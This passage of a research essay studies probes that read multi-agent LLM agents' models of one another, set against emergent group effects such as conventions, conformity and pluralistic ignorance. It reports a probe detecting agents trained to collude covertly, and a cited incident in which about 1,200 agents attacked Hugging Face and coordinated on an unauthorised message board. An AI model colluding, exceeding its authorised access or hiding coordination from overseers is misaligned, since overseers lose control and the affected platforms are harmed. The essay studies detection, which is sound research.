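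The probe trained with decliners separated groups with the trained-in goal from groups running on the honest copy with an AUROC of 0.995. There was no collusion instruction to read, so the probe must also respond to something else. It scored 0.991 on messages that agents wrote before any colluder had argued for the target in public. But the colluders' replies may have changed the model's style in a way the probe detects, and the test covered only ten scenarios. The alarm threshold also didn't carry over. At the setting meant to give 1% false alarms, the probe flagged every group with the trained-in goal but also 21% of groups running on the honest copy.

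Steering gives some evidence that the model uses the direction. When the researchers removed it from colluders' activations while the colluders were writing, collusion succeeded in 26% of attempts, down from 41%. Removing a random direction gave 43%. Pushing decliners along the direction did not make them collude. Mohsin and Rahman suggest the direction represents having an active goal that the agent hasn't refused, but say they haven't tested this directly.

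### Testing a probe for what A expects of B

Suppose a researcher wants to read whether agent A expects agent B to cooperate. In half of the training runs, A's prompt says "B is a reliable partner", and in the other half it says that B often breaks agreements. If the researcher uses these sentences as labels, a probe can score 1.00 by detecting which sentence is in the prompt. Such a probe can be wrong about what A expects, because A may have read that B is reliable but now expect B to break a promise after watching it break three.

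The labels should therefore come from A, such as from its answers to questions about B or from moves that make sense only if it expects cooperation. The controls below adapt those used for collusion.

| Control | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Include runs in which the prompt calls B reliable but B has broken its word, and the reverse | Whether the probe reads the description of B or A's current expectation |
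| Delete the sentence about B and read the same messages again | How much of the score depends on that sentence |
| Put the same sentence about B in every prompt, and vary only how B behaves | Whether the probe can detect an expectation that A formed from evidence |
| Say nothing about B in the prompt | Whether the probe works when A has to infer everything |
| Predict A's expectation from B's past moves and message lengths, without activations | Whether the activations add anything |
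| Include cases where A expects cooperation but plans to defect, and the reverse | Whether the probe reads A's own plan |
| Take the reading before B moves | Whether the probe is using the outcome |
| Steer A along the probe's direction | Whether A's moves depend on the reading |
| Use new wordings and tasks, at a low false-alarm rate | Whether the threshold holds up outside the training data |

As with probes for a partner's goals, the probe could pick up A's own plan instead, since an agent often cooperates when it expects cooperation. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a related problem in models that reason in writing. At some positions, probes recovered the answer the model was about to mention much more accurately than its final answer. The paper recommends testing for both answers at the same position. It also notes that a probe's failure to train is not evidence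 that the information is missing, so a failed partner probe would not show that A lacks the information.

Steering is on the list because, as *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues, reading and steering together make a stronger test than either alone.

Combining partner readings makes the instruction problem worse. A group of five agents would produce 20 readings, one for each ordered pair (A's view of B, B's view of A and so on). Suppose each reading doubles the odds that the agents trust one another. If the readings were independent, together they would raise the odds by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. But if all five prompts contain the line "your colleagues are reliable" and the probe detects only that line, all 20 readings will agree and provide no more evidence than one.

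## When members' models of one another would predict the group

Suppose a probe passes all of these controls, so that a researcher really can read how far each agent expects the others to cooperate. Getting from those readings to a forecast of what the group will do takes an argument with four premises:

- Each agent has a model of its partners that a probe can read.
- Each agent acts on that model.
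- Each agent updates the model in a regular way when its partners send messages or make moves.
- Nothing else affects the joint outcome.

If all four are true, the researcher can read every agent's beliefs, work out each agent's next move, update the beliefs to reflect those moves, and repeat.

### Two agents who want to match

Two agents, X and Y, each choose A or B in every round and score a point when their choices match. Each holds a probability that the other will choose A, and chooses A if this probability is above 0.5. After each round,

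new probability = 0.8 × old probability + (0.2 if the partner chose A, 0 if it chose B)

If X starts at 0.70 and Y at 0.45, X chooses A and Y chooses B. X's probability then falls to 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56, and Y's rises to 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.56, so both choose A in round two. If X starts at 0.55 and Y at 0.30, they make the same first-round choices, but both probabilities then become 0.44 and both agents choose B. Two other combinations of starting probabilities also lead X to choose A and Y to choose B in round one.

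| Starting probabilities (X, Y) | Round 1 | Probabilities after round 1 | Round 2 | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.45 | A, B | 0.56, 0.56 | A, A | Both always choose A |
| 0.55, 0.30 | A, B | 0.44, 0.44 | B, B | Both always choose B |
| 0.55, 0.45 | A, B | 0.44, 0.56 | B, A | They swap every round and never match |
| 0.70, 0.30 | A, B | 0.56, 0.44 | A, B | They swap every round and never match |

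The first-round record shows the same two letters in all four cases, but readings of the two probabilities distinguish them. This advantage is brief because the records differ from round two onwards. If partner readings help to forecast real groups, they should therefore help most in the first few rounds.

Real agents don't always follow their beliefs. Suppose each agent does so 80% of the time and otherwise makes the other choice. After seeing the first round, a researcher who has the readings can forecast the second correctly 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), which is how often both agents follow their beliefs. Without the readings, the best guess is right only 34% of the time if the first two rows of the table are equally likely. With the readings, a forecast of round two made before round one is right about 54% of the time, because one agent's unexpected first move can also change what the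 other comes to believe.

If ten agents each follow their beliefs 80% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that all ten do so is only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. But predicting what most of the group will do doesn't require predicting every agent correctly. If all ten expect A, at least six will choose A about 97% of the time. Copies of one model may well depart from their beliefs together, though. Llama's preference for the letter A, for example, would push every copy the same way.

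### Types and interactive decision processes

The idea that an agent's beliefs about others determine its behaviour comes from game theory. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players* (1967), the economist John Harsanyi studied games in which players don't know each other's payoffs or beliefs. He gave each player a *type*, which contains all the private information that matters for the player's decisions. A player who assigns probabilities to the others' types and knows what each type would do can choose a best reply.

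*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extended this idea to agents that plan over many steps. It builds on the *partially observable Markov decision process*, a standard model of a single agent that can't see the true state of the world. The agent acts, receives a noisy observation and a reward, and updates its probabilities for each possible state.

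Their example is a game with two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, opening the tiger door loses 100, and listening loses 1. When the agent listens, it hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. With one move left, it should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is, because otherwise listening loses less on average. One growl from the left makes it 85% sure, and two make it 97% sure. The agent doesn't need to remember the individual growls, because its belief, the current probability for where the tiger is, is a *sufficient statistic* for the history, meaning that it summarizes everything the growls showed.

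In the version with two agents, the tiger moves to a random door whenever either agent opens one. If the other agent has just opened a door, the two growls the first agent heard are no longer evidence of where the tiger is. The first agent hears doors creak, but only with 90% accuracy, so it also has to estimate what the other agent has heard and whether the other agent would open a door as a result. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call this an *interactive* decision process. The agent's belief is a probability distribution over pairs of a world state and a model of the other agent, and the agent's policy maps that belief to an action.

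The framework assumes that no agent can directly see or alter another's model. Agents that exchange activations might violate this assumption, but agents that exchange only text satisfy it, because a message changes a partner's beliefs only when the partner reads it.

The four premises also leave out an agent's goals and its beliefs about the world, which the theory includes in the agent's type along with its model of others. In the matching game, we can predict X's move from its expectation of A with probability 0.70 only because we also know that X wants to match. A researcher would have to read each agent's goal or learn it from the instructions.

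Interactive decision processes support the argument only in part, because they describe what an ideal reasoner should do, and language models may behave differently. Each process also takes the perspective of a single agent, so to forecast a group, a researcher has to run every agent's process side by side and add the real environment, which no agent knows fully.

### Whether there is a model to read, and whether agents act on it

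The main doubt about the first premise is that language models seem to assemble some beliefs only when a question requires them, so a probe might find nothing between questions.

The best time to probe an agent for its model of a partner is just before it chooses a move that depends on that partner, because it then has its own reason to work out what the partner will do. Sobotka and colleagues probed at that point, and their probes worked without the models being asked about the opponent. But some of the models played well even when the opponent's type was hard to decode, perhaps by choosing directly from past moves and payoffs. If so, they had no model of the opponent's type to read, and a forecast based on past moves would have done as well. Researchers therefore have to check whether agents model one another in each kind of task.

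The belief-action gap is a problem for the second premise, because a forecast that assumes best replies will fail if agents don't make them. But the argument holds as long as the link between belief and action is regular, even if it is irrational, and a researcher can estimate that link from earlier games. Suppose an agent chooses A 95% of the time when its belief recommends A, and 60% of the time when its belief recommends B. In the second row of the table, where both beliefs recommend B, two such agents would both choose B in round two only 16% of the time, and both choose A 36% of the time. A forecaster who knew about the bias would predict these rates correctly.

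This keeps the forecast from failing but makes the readings less useful. As the 60% rises toward 95%, the agent's move depends less on what it believes, and a forecaster can learn more by simply counting how often the agent chooses A.

### Whether beliefs change in a regular way

In the experiments by Sobotka and colleagues, decoded beliefs followed Bayes' rule less and less closely as games went on. When the researchers reduced Llama's activations from round 15 to the few directions along which they varied most across games, those directions separated games more clearly by the opponent's first move than by its type.

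The argument doesn't require agents to update by Bayes' rule, and in the matching game the researcher's assumed update size can be somewhat wrong. The example gives the latest move a weight of 0.2, but any weight between about 0.09 and 0.29 gives the same second round for the first two rows of the table. The researcher can also take new readings after every message, so errors in the assumed rule don't build up.

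Conversation is harder to predict than a matrix game, where each move is A or B. A message can be any paragraph, and its effect on the reader's beliefs depends on the whole network. To look three messages ahead, a researcher would have to predict the messages as well as the beliefs. Fresh readings can help forecast each agent's next action, but they are much less useful beyond that.

### What else could drive the outcome

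Copies of one model can coordinate without communication, so their shared weights might explain the outcome better than their models of each other. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested this with games played only once, in which each agent knew the other was a copy of itself. In two-player games, several models scored above the Nash equilibrium in most types of game. The open-weight models scored below it in games where the players do better by choosing different actions, and in "battle of the sexes", where they want to match but prefer different options.

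A copy might reason that its twin will think as it does, which would be a partner model, but habit alone would produce a similar pattern. If each copy picks A 90% of the time for no strategic reason, two copies match in 82% of rounds and differ in 18%, compared with 50% each for players who choose at random. Such copies would do well when the aim is to match and badly when it is to differ, even though neither represents the other. In the paper's team games, coordination was much less reliable.

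Members' models of one another do seem to explain some group failures. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), pairs of agents that both reasoned one step ahead about each other tended to fail at matching their choices. After a miss, each expected the other to switch, so keeping its own choice would have seemed sensible, and they would miss again. Other mismatched pairs kept alternating between the same two options, like the agents in the third row of the table. The agents were instructed to reason this way, and the experiment didn't use probes.

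Agents' behaviour can also depend on how they are built. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi mention processor speed and available memory, and suggest adding such details to an agent's type when the gain in accuracy justifies the extra complexity. For language models, the equivalents include a context that has grown too long, a tool that fails, and the order in which a scheduler runs the agents.

A defender of the proposal can accept all this and weaken the fourth premise, so that the agents' models of their partners have to predict only what the shared weights, the environment and the agents' own goals do not explain. Even then, some group outcomes may involve facts that no agent represents.

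### What the readings cost, and what a joint graph would add

Ten agents have 10 × 9 = 90 first-order partner models, such as A's model of B. A second-order model is what A thinks B thinks of C, where C can be A itself, and there are 10 × 9 × 9 = 810 of these. A third level adds 7,290. Few real groups need all of these models. If each agent deals with only two others, there are 20 first-order models and 40 second-order ones.

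Computing these readings takes little compute. Reading all 900 first- and second-order models from activations of 4,096 numbers each takes about 3.7 million multiplications, while a language model with 8 billion parameters does billions to produce one token. Building probes that work takes far more effort. Sobotka's probe for the matrix games trained on 2,600 labelled games, and at that rate 90 separate probes would need 234,000. One probe could work for every partner if the model encoded them all in the same way, but the researcher would then need to know which partner each reading refers to. Evidence that probes can read second-order beliefs at all is still preliminary.

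Reading a belief from a language model takes far less computation than calculating the ideal belief. According to Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, if an agent considers M models of its partner at each level of nesting, planning to depth l amounts to solving about Mˡ ordinary decision processes. With ten models and three levels, that is about 1,000 processes, each of which can be very hard to solve. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduced the computation by tracking a sample of possible beliefs at each level instead of the full distribution. A language model has already made its own approximation, good or bad, so a researcher only has to read the result.

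Unlike the readings, a joint computational graph could show which sentence in which message raised X's probability to 0.70. It could also reveal a cause that nobody had thought to train a probe for. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) made such graphs a little more realistic for single models by adding an explanation of attention, which earlier versions had held fixed.

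The graphs are still incomplete and take a lot of compute to produce. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* calculates the direct effect of every active feature and input token on every later feature and on the output, and it adds "error nodes" for computation the features don't capture. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, found that a small part of a model's graph, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce its most probable next tokens. A pruned graph may therefore miss less probable tokens, and sampling one of those can change the course of a conversation.

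A graph for one prompt may not apply to the next either, and each agent in a conversation receives a new prompt at every turn. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), an earlier version of the work on finding circuits from a single run, traced circuits for sentences in which a model has to name the person who receives something, such as "John gave a drink to". It found no single circuit even for this simple task, though the circuits fell into a small number of groups.

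| | Partner readings | Joint computational graph |
|---|---|---|
| What a researcher gets | Values of chosen beliefs for every agent, at every turn | The path from one message or feature to one output |
| What it misses | Anything without a probe, and how a belief arose | Other runs of the same group, and whatever the features don't capture |
| Main cost | Labelled data and controls | Computing time for each token, then joining the graphs |
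| Useful for | Forecasting many runs | Explaining one run |

The two methods could be combined. If the readings show that a vote turned when one agent stopped expecting support from another, a researcher could trace only the tokens around that change. At 20 minutes per graph, tracing ten tokens would take a little over three hours, compared with the 139 days estimated earlier for tracing every token that ten agents write.

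### Having the agents write their beliefs down

If what matters is each agent's view of the others, developers could require agents to record it in text instead of using probes. In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose storing each agent's beliefs in a graph outside the model. Each entry holds the belief's strength and uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of the source, and its vulnerability to manipulation.

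A language model translates each incoming message into proposed changes to the graph. A filter then rejects large changes that have little evidence behind them and affect a vulnerable belief. For groups, the system gives less weight to agreement that seems to come from coordinated or dependent sources, because ten accounts repeating a claim may provide no more evidence than one account.

One of their examples is the party game Werewolf, in which hidden wolves try to survive the villagers' votes. Wolf A accuses its partner, wolf B, and the villagers vote B out, then trust A because the accusation was true. In the proposed system, a villager would record the accusation as true without raising its rating of A's reliability. A monitor could also use the record to see why the villager did or didn't trust A.

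The tests so far evaluate the filter, and none used written beliefs to forecast what a group would do. In a test of a prototype, GPT-4o mini judged another language model's direct responses to 1,013 deceptive image-and-text cases and rated 68% of them unsafe. With the filter, this fell to 8%, and the system wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. In 400 attacks through tools and memory, agents without the filter chose the attacker's tool 6.5% of the time, and the filter blocked all of these choices. Li and colleagues also simulated the Werewolf trick, but their simulation assumed how beliefs change, so it shows only what would follow if the filter worked as intended.

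*Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) comes closer to this. Three agents delivered food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city, where a district lost health when any supply ran short. In some runs, each agent privately wrote down what it expected the others to do before choosing its own action. Stronger models sometimes coordinated better with this step, while weaker ones often predicted their partners wrongly and chose conflicting actions. GPT-4o did well with or without it. The five models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not apply to current ones.

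Written beliefs are easy to inspect, and in Sobotka's games they strongly influenced the models' choices. But a written belief may not be the one the agent acts on. It may be less accurate than what a probe can decode, and an agent that is secretly colluding could write innocent expectations for the monitor to read. Developers could force the agent to choose its move from the written record alone, but the language model that updates the record and picks the move would still have its own activations, which might contain information missing from the record.

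Li's team has the model predict the result of several levels of "A thinks that B thinks" in one step, without writing out each level. This takes less computation, but it moves the deeper reasoning back inside the network, where only probes could reach it. Text is better for beliefs that an agent has no reason to hide, and probes can test whether the text matches what the model encodes.

### An experiment that would decide it

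The proposal makes two claims that an experiment could test. Partner readings should improve forecasts of what a group does, and altering one agent's partner model should change the group in the way that the readings predict. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Run many groups on a task with a countable outcome, such as which of two options they settle on, and vary what each agent knows privately.
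2. Before each round, read every agent's partner models with probes trained on other groups.
3. Train one predictor of the outcome on the full text, including the agents' private instructions and all past moves. Train a second on the same text plus the readings. Compare them on new groups.
4. In further groups, steer one agent's partner model, and check whether the outcome shifts as the second predictor says it should.

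The text predictor has to be as strong as possible, since a weak one is easy to beat. Because of the data-processing limit, a gain over it would show only that the readings make information easier to use. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) made a similar comparison with stories and found that activations from four models predicted the next type of event better than two text-based predictors. Average precision, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.04 to 0.09 higher, and the advantage was concentrated at the very next event. The paper warns that such a gain doesn't show that the text lacks the information.

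A gain could also come from the language model's general skill at reading conversations. Shapira and colleagues improved their forecasts with activations from a small outside model that was given only the public exchange, even when they had no earlier games by the agent. The deciding experiment therefore needs such a model as a control. If its activations help as much as the agents' own, the gain doesn't come from the agents' models of one another.

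The matching game shows what to look for in the steering step. In the third row of the table, X starts at 0.55 and Y at 0.45, and they never match. Steering X's probability up to 0.70 before round one should leave that round unchanged, because X chooses A either way. In round two, X should stay with A and the two should match. In round three, Y should choose A instead of B. Y's activations were not steered, so the change would have reached Y only through X's move.

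If agents follow their beliefs 80% of the time, steering X should raise the share of groups in which both choose A in round two from about 22% to about 54%. These figures allow for unexpected first moves, which can change what the partner believes. About 35 groups with steering and 35 without would usually be enough to detect the difference. If steering changed X's belief in only 30% of groups, the share would reach only about 32%, and detecting the difference would take about 320 groups with steering and 320 without.

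Steering could also produce this result without changing what X expects of Y, if the direction only makes X more likely to say "A". To rule this out, the researcher can use a second game in which the agents score by choosing differently. Raising X's belief that Y will choose A should now push X towards B, while a direction that only favours the letter A would still push X towards A.

The two halves of the experiment could give different results. If the readings improve the forecast but steering has no effect, the agents encode predictive information that they don't use. If steering works but the readings don't improve the forecast, the partner models do affect the group, but the text alone is enough to predict its behaviour. The readings would still help to explain that behaviour.

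No published study seems to have run the whole experiment. Shapira and colleagues come closest to the forecasting half, but they studied two-player games, used an outside reader and did no steering. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents' behaviour in a coordination game with their written reasoning and the probabilities they assign to each action. Those probabilities describe the agent's own next move, not what it expects its partner to do.

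Mohsin and Rahman changed a group's outcome by removing a direction from the colluders' activations, but that direction seems to encode an agent's own goal rather than its estimate of another agent. Ehrlich and colleagues replaced an estimate of another agent and got the predicted change, but in small networks that watched simple simulated machines. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most successful explanations of what happens inside language models come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and the mechanisms behind agents' failures in realistic settings remain largely unknown. In a conversation, every message changes the next agent's input, so researchers would have to take readings and steer the agents while the group is running.

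## Group behaviour that no member represents

The main objection to reading partner models is that a group can do something that none of its members represents. Lee and colleagues hold that failures in groups of language models "cannot be understood by examining individual agents in isolation". If so, even perfect readings from every agent would miss these failures.

The objection confuses unrepresented outcomes with underivable ones. An outcome is *unrepresented* if no member's activations encode it. It is *underivable* if no one could work out the outcome or its odds, even knowing every member's beliefs about the others, how each member responds to messages, and the rules of the interaction. Only underivable outcomes would defeat the proposal. In the matching game, X and Y could swap choices forever while each expected to match in the next round. Neither agent represented the stalemate,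 but anyone who knew both starting probabilities and the update rule could derive it.

Even when an outcome is derivable, partner readings may be unnecessary, because the text alone may be enough to derive it.

### Conventions that nobody chose

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied a *naming game* played by 24 copies of one model. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each names one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt lists its last five games but doesn't mention a wider population. The researchers prompt the agent to predict a player's next choice and use the prediction as the agent's move.

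With each of the four models tested (three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), the whole population settled on one letter. Three of the models took about 15 rounds, where a round is as many games as there are agents. Populations of 200 agents also agreed on a letter, as did populations choosing from all 26 letters. Nobody had told the agents that there was a group, so probably none of them represented the group's convention.

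The populations also favoured certain letters, even when a single agent had no preference. In a version with only Q and M, Llama-3.1-70B chose M 50.8% of the time on its first move, which is consistent with chance. The table shows its choices after two games. An unbiased agent would have the same figure in both columns.

| History after two games | Chance of choosing M | Chance of choosing Q, if Q and M trade places in the history |
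|---|---|---|
| Played Q, then M, and missed both times | 54.9% | 15.2% |
| Matched on Q, then played Q again and missed | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Played Q and missed, then matched on M | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Matched on M twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |

These eight histories are about equally likely, and averaging over them gives a 56.3% chance that an agent chooses M in the third game. More than three quarters of this bias comes from the top row. An agent that has missed twice has played each letter once and seen each letter once, yet it usually chooses M next. M then produces more matches, which lead more agents to keep choosing it.

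Ashery and colleagues conclude that the collective bias is hard to deduce from agents studied in isolation. That is true of an agent with an empty memory, but the start of the bias already appears in the table, which shows how one agent responds to each history.

In a follow-up, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, turned this into a method. For two competing words, they extracted the probability that a model would choose each word given every possible memory. A memory of five games has only 4⁵ = 1,024 possible contents, so this is feasible. They then simulated populations whose agents drew words from the stored probabilities, and the results closely matched games played by the models themselves. For very large populations, they replaced the simulation with an equation:

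dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i will have memory k after playing an agent with memory j.

In tests of four models and eleven word pairs, interaction could strengthen or reverse a model's initial preference, or create one where there had been none. For one pair, a single Llama agent preferred one word, but groups of six or more mostly settled on the other. For "her" and "his", the four models started with nearly identical preferences, but populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and populations of GPT-4o and Llama on "his". Above a certain size, which ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, populations that reached agreement always chose the same word.

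No agent represents these outcomes, but they can be derived. Separate readings of what an agent expects its partner to do would add little, because the agent's move is itself a prediction of another player's choice, and its output probabilities show that expectation. The probabilities also show more than the text does. After two misses, the agent's record looks balanced between Q and M, and only the probabilities show that it leans towards M.

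Reading agents' current beliefs would be less useful for predicting whether a convention will last. Ashery and colleagues let a population agree on a letter, then added agents that always played the other one. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% for Llama-3-70B (one agent in a population of 48) to 67% for Llama-2-70B. Populations of Llama-3.1-70B that had agreed on the weaker letter abandoned it without any such agents. Beforehand, nearly every agent would have expected the agreed letter with near certainty, just as agents with a stable convention do. To tell a stable convention from an unstable one, a researcher would need to know how the agents respond when a partner breaks the convention.

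### When chance picks the winner

In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) models these games with agents that each hold a probability for every name. A speaker draws a name from its probabilities, and the listener moves its own probabilities a fixed fraction of the way towards that name. X and Y updated in the same way, with a fraction of 0.2.

When agents communicate by sending a single sampled name, one speaker's arbitrary choice becomes the listener's evidence, and the population drifts towards agreement. If they could send each other their full probabilities instead, a population that started with every agent evenly split would stay that way. In experiments with GPT-4o and the names "Dog" and "Cat", groups of 8 agents settled on different names in different runs, mostly by chance. Groups of 800 consistently settled on "Cat" because the agents shared a weak preference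 for it.

In Tanaka's model, when no name has an advantage, an exchange on average leaves the population's mean probability for "Cat" unchanged. Since the population eventually agrees on one name, the chance that "Cat" wins must equal the current mean. If the mean is 0.5, a researcher who can read every agent perfectly can predict the winner no better than by tossing a coin. If the mean has drifted to 0.8, the correct forecast is an 80% chance that "Cat" wins.

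A researcher can derive the odds, but even a joint computational graph couldn't predict the winner, because the sampling software determines it. The text would be enough to work out each agent's probabilities if the researcher knew their starting values and how far each message shifts them. Readings would mainly help when those quantities are unknown or differ between agents.

### Conformity in debates

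In a multi-agent debate, agents answer a question separately, then read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents build stock portfolios in this way. The study varied the *sampling temperature*, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. At a low temperature, a modest initial preference for US companies became a shared bias within one or two rounds. At higher temperatures, the initial bias affected the groups less.

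Okawa explains this with an equation from the physics of magnets. Let m be the group's position between two options, from −1 (everyone chooses the second) to +1 (everyone chooses the first). In simplified form,

m in the next round = tanh(k·m + b)

where b is each agent's own bias and k measures conformity. k rises with the number of other agents that each agent sees and falls as the temperature rises.

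Suppose b is 0.05, so an agent on its own chooses the first option 52.5% of the time. If k is 0.5, the group settles at about 55 to 45. If k is 2, m rises from 0.05 to 0.15, 0.33, 0.62 and then 0.86, and the group settles at about 98 to 2. The behaviour changes around k = 1, though gradually in small groups.

Okawa estimated the conformity and bias of 11 models from how their answers changed between rounds of debate, without using activations. Estimates from groups of three identical agents closely predicted what happened when GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek debated together. The mixed groups reached a weaker consensus, with a final m between −0.5 and 0.2, compared with −0.7 to 0.5 for the groups of identical agents.

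The estimated conformity of the GPT models was negative, which fits the explanation badly. Models with negative conformity should move away from the majority, yet Okawa shows a weak bias growing into near-consensus in models including GPT-4.1 Nano. The estimates may describe the group's trajectory well without measuring conformity in the ordinary sense.

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured an individual agent's response and used it to predict the group's. Each agent learned which of two opinions every other agent supported, then chose one. It had no memory of earlier choices. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, nearly every response fitted the same curve:

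probability of choosing the first opinion = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here β is the pull of the majority and h is the model's own bias. If β is 2 and h is 0.2, an agent chooses the first opinion 69% of the time when the others are evenly split. But if nearly everyone starts with the second opinion, about 94% of the group keeps supporting it, even though its members are biased against it. De Marzo and colleagues calculated which combinations of β and h can trap a group like this. More than 60% of the opinion pairs they tried on Gemma 3 27B fell in that region, and simulations that started with 95% support for the disfavoured opinion largely confirmed the region's boundary.

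A temporary intervention can also have a lasting effect. For one contested pair of opinions, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50, then removed them. The group kept the new opinion. None of the remaining agents remembered the added ones, so none represented the cause of the group's opinion. The effect persisted in the current opinions, which every agent could read. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, the group returned to its original view even after 225 such agents had been added and removed.

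Partner readings would probably add little to a forecast of these debates, since each agent's prompt already lists what the others think, but they could help explain why an agent follows the majority. It may treat ten matching answers as evidence that the answer is right, or it may simply tend to agree. To find out which, a researcher could tell the agent that the other ten are copies of one model with the same bias. This should make the agent less willing to follow them if it was weighing evidence, but not if it simply tends to agree.

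### When everyone misjudges the others

*Pluralistic ignorance* occurs when most members of a group privately reject a norm but follow it in public, each believing that the others support it. No member represents the group's true opinion, and each member's model of the others contradicts it. These mistaken models explain the group's behaviour.

YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, tested eight models on 100 scenarios, such as a company ordering its staff back to the office five days a week. In each scenario, 16 of 20 agents had instructions to oppose the policy privately and 4 to support it. The agents then held two rounds of discussion with eight speakers each. Depending on the model, 64% (GPT-4o-mini) to 94% (Kimi-K2.7) of the opponents who spoke did not express opposition. A keyword count classified the statements and treated neutral ones as conforming. Human raters agreed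 with the count 82% of the time, and it seemed to underestimate conformity by about 12 points.

YS then added a message from an agent that voiced serious concerns and asked whether it was the only one. Public opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48% of scenarios with GPT-4o, and in 0 to 26% with the other models.

The experiment doesn't show that misjudgement caused the silence. YS asked each agent privately what it thought of the policy, but not what it thought the others believed. The prompts also gave the opponents a reason to think they were in the minority and told them they wanted to fit in. A probe for the belief that they were in the minority could therefore succeed by detecting the sentence in the prompt, as the collusion probes did. When YS removed both instructions, conformity fell but was still between 52 and 92%. The agents may have misjudged each other after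 reading the discussion, or been reluctant to disagree regardless of what they thought the others believed.

Partner readings could separate these explanations. Of each opponent's 19 colleagues, 15 (79%) also oppose the policy. Suppose every opponent in one group believes that only 10% of its colleagues agree with it, while every opponent in another group knows the true figure but fears the boss. The two groups could produce the same discussion and the same private answers about the policy. Publishing an anonymous poll would give opponents in the first group a reason to speak up, but those in the second would learn nothing new from it.

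The single dissenter is a much weaker test than a poll, because an agent that thinks 2 of its 19 colleagues oppose the policy would raise its estimate only to 3, which may not be enough to change what it does. In the studies of people that YS cites, revealing the true spread of opinion quickly changed behaviour. Revealing the true spread to language models, with readings before and after, would show whether the agents had misjudged each other and whether correcting the mistake made them speak.

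### Copied text and shared files

Some group behaviour may not involve partner models at all. Lee and colleagues describe *toxic agreement*, in which agents amplify harmful content by repeating each other's words. In their hypothetical example, two agents discuss whether to exclude a group of people from a forum, and an attention head in one agent copies the last harmful word the other wrote. Copying the word doesn't require any estimate of what the other agent believes or wants.

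A researcher could test whether an agent's model of its partner affects what it repeats by moving the same words from the partner's message to a web page. If the agent repeats them just as often, its model of the partner has little effect on what it repeats. The text alone would then be enough to show what spread. Patching, which Meng and colleagues used to follow messages into the agents that read them, could show how it spread.

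Agents can also influence each other without exchanging messages. Biologists use the word *stigmergy* for coordination through traces left in a shared environment, such as the scent trails of ants. In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models that leave files, tools and other artefacts for one another. They discuss TerraLingua, a simulated world in which agents have limited lifespans and later agents use what earlier ones left behind, so an agent may never meet the one whose artefacts it uses.

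Suppose one agent writes "the login test is broken, skip it" in a shared notes file. Ten agents later read the file and skip the test, and a faulty login page goes live. Each agent has a belief about the test, but none needs a belief about the others. The file's history explains the result. Examining how the agents represent one another could show, at most, how far each reader trusted the author.

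Models of partners can still matter when agents coordinate through a shared space. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) summarises a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. They divided up work, and some risked failing their own tasks to produce information for the others. This suggests those agents had some idea of what the others needed, which a probe might be able to detect.

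The investigation involved about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long. The text may contain all the information, but there was too much of it for people to read. If reliable probes had existed, their readings could have directed investigators to the points where agents began to take account of one another.

### Tracing, questioning and labelling

Flint and colleagues could predict the behaviour of whole populations by querying one model on its own, as long as the queries covered the situations the population would produce. This result counts against the literal version of Lee and colleagues' claim about isolated agents. Even in the forum example, the cause is in a single agent's attention head, and researchers could find it by studying that agent together with the message it received, without building a joint graph.

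Lee and colleagues have a stronger case for fixing failures. A conformity curve can be used to predict that a group will conform, but it doesn't show how to prevent this without also preventing useful agreement. They propose *mechanism cards*, which would list the components responsible for a failure, the causal evidence, the predictions that follow and the places to intervene. Partner readings alone would not supply this information, because they don't show how a belief arose.

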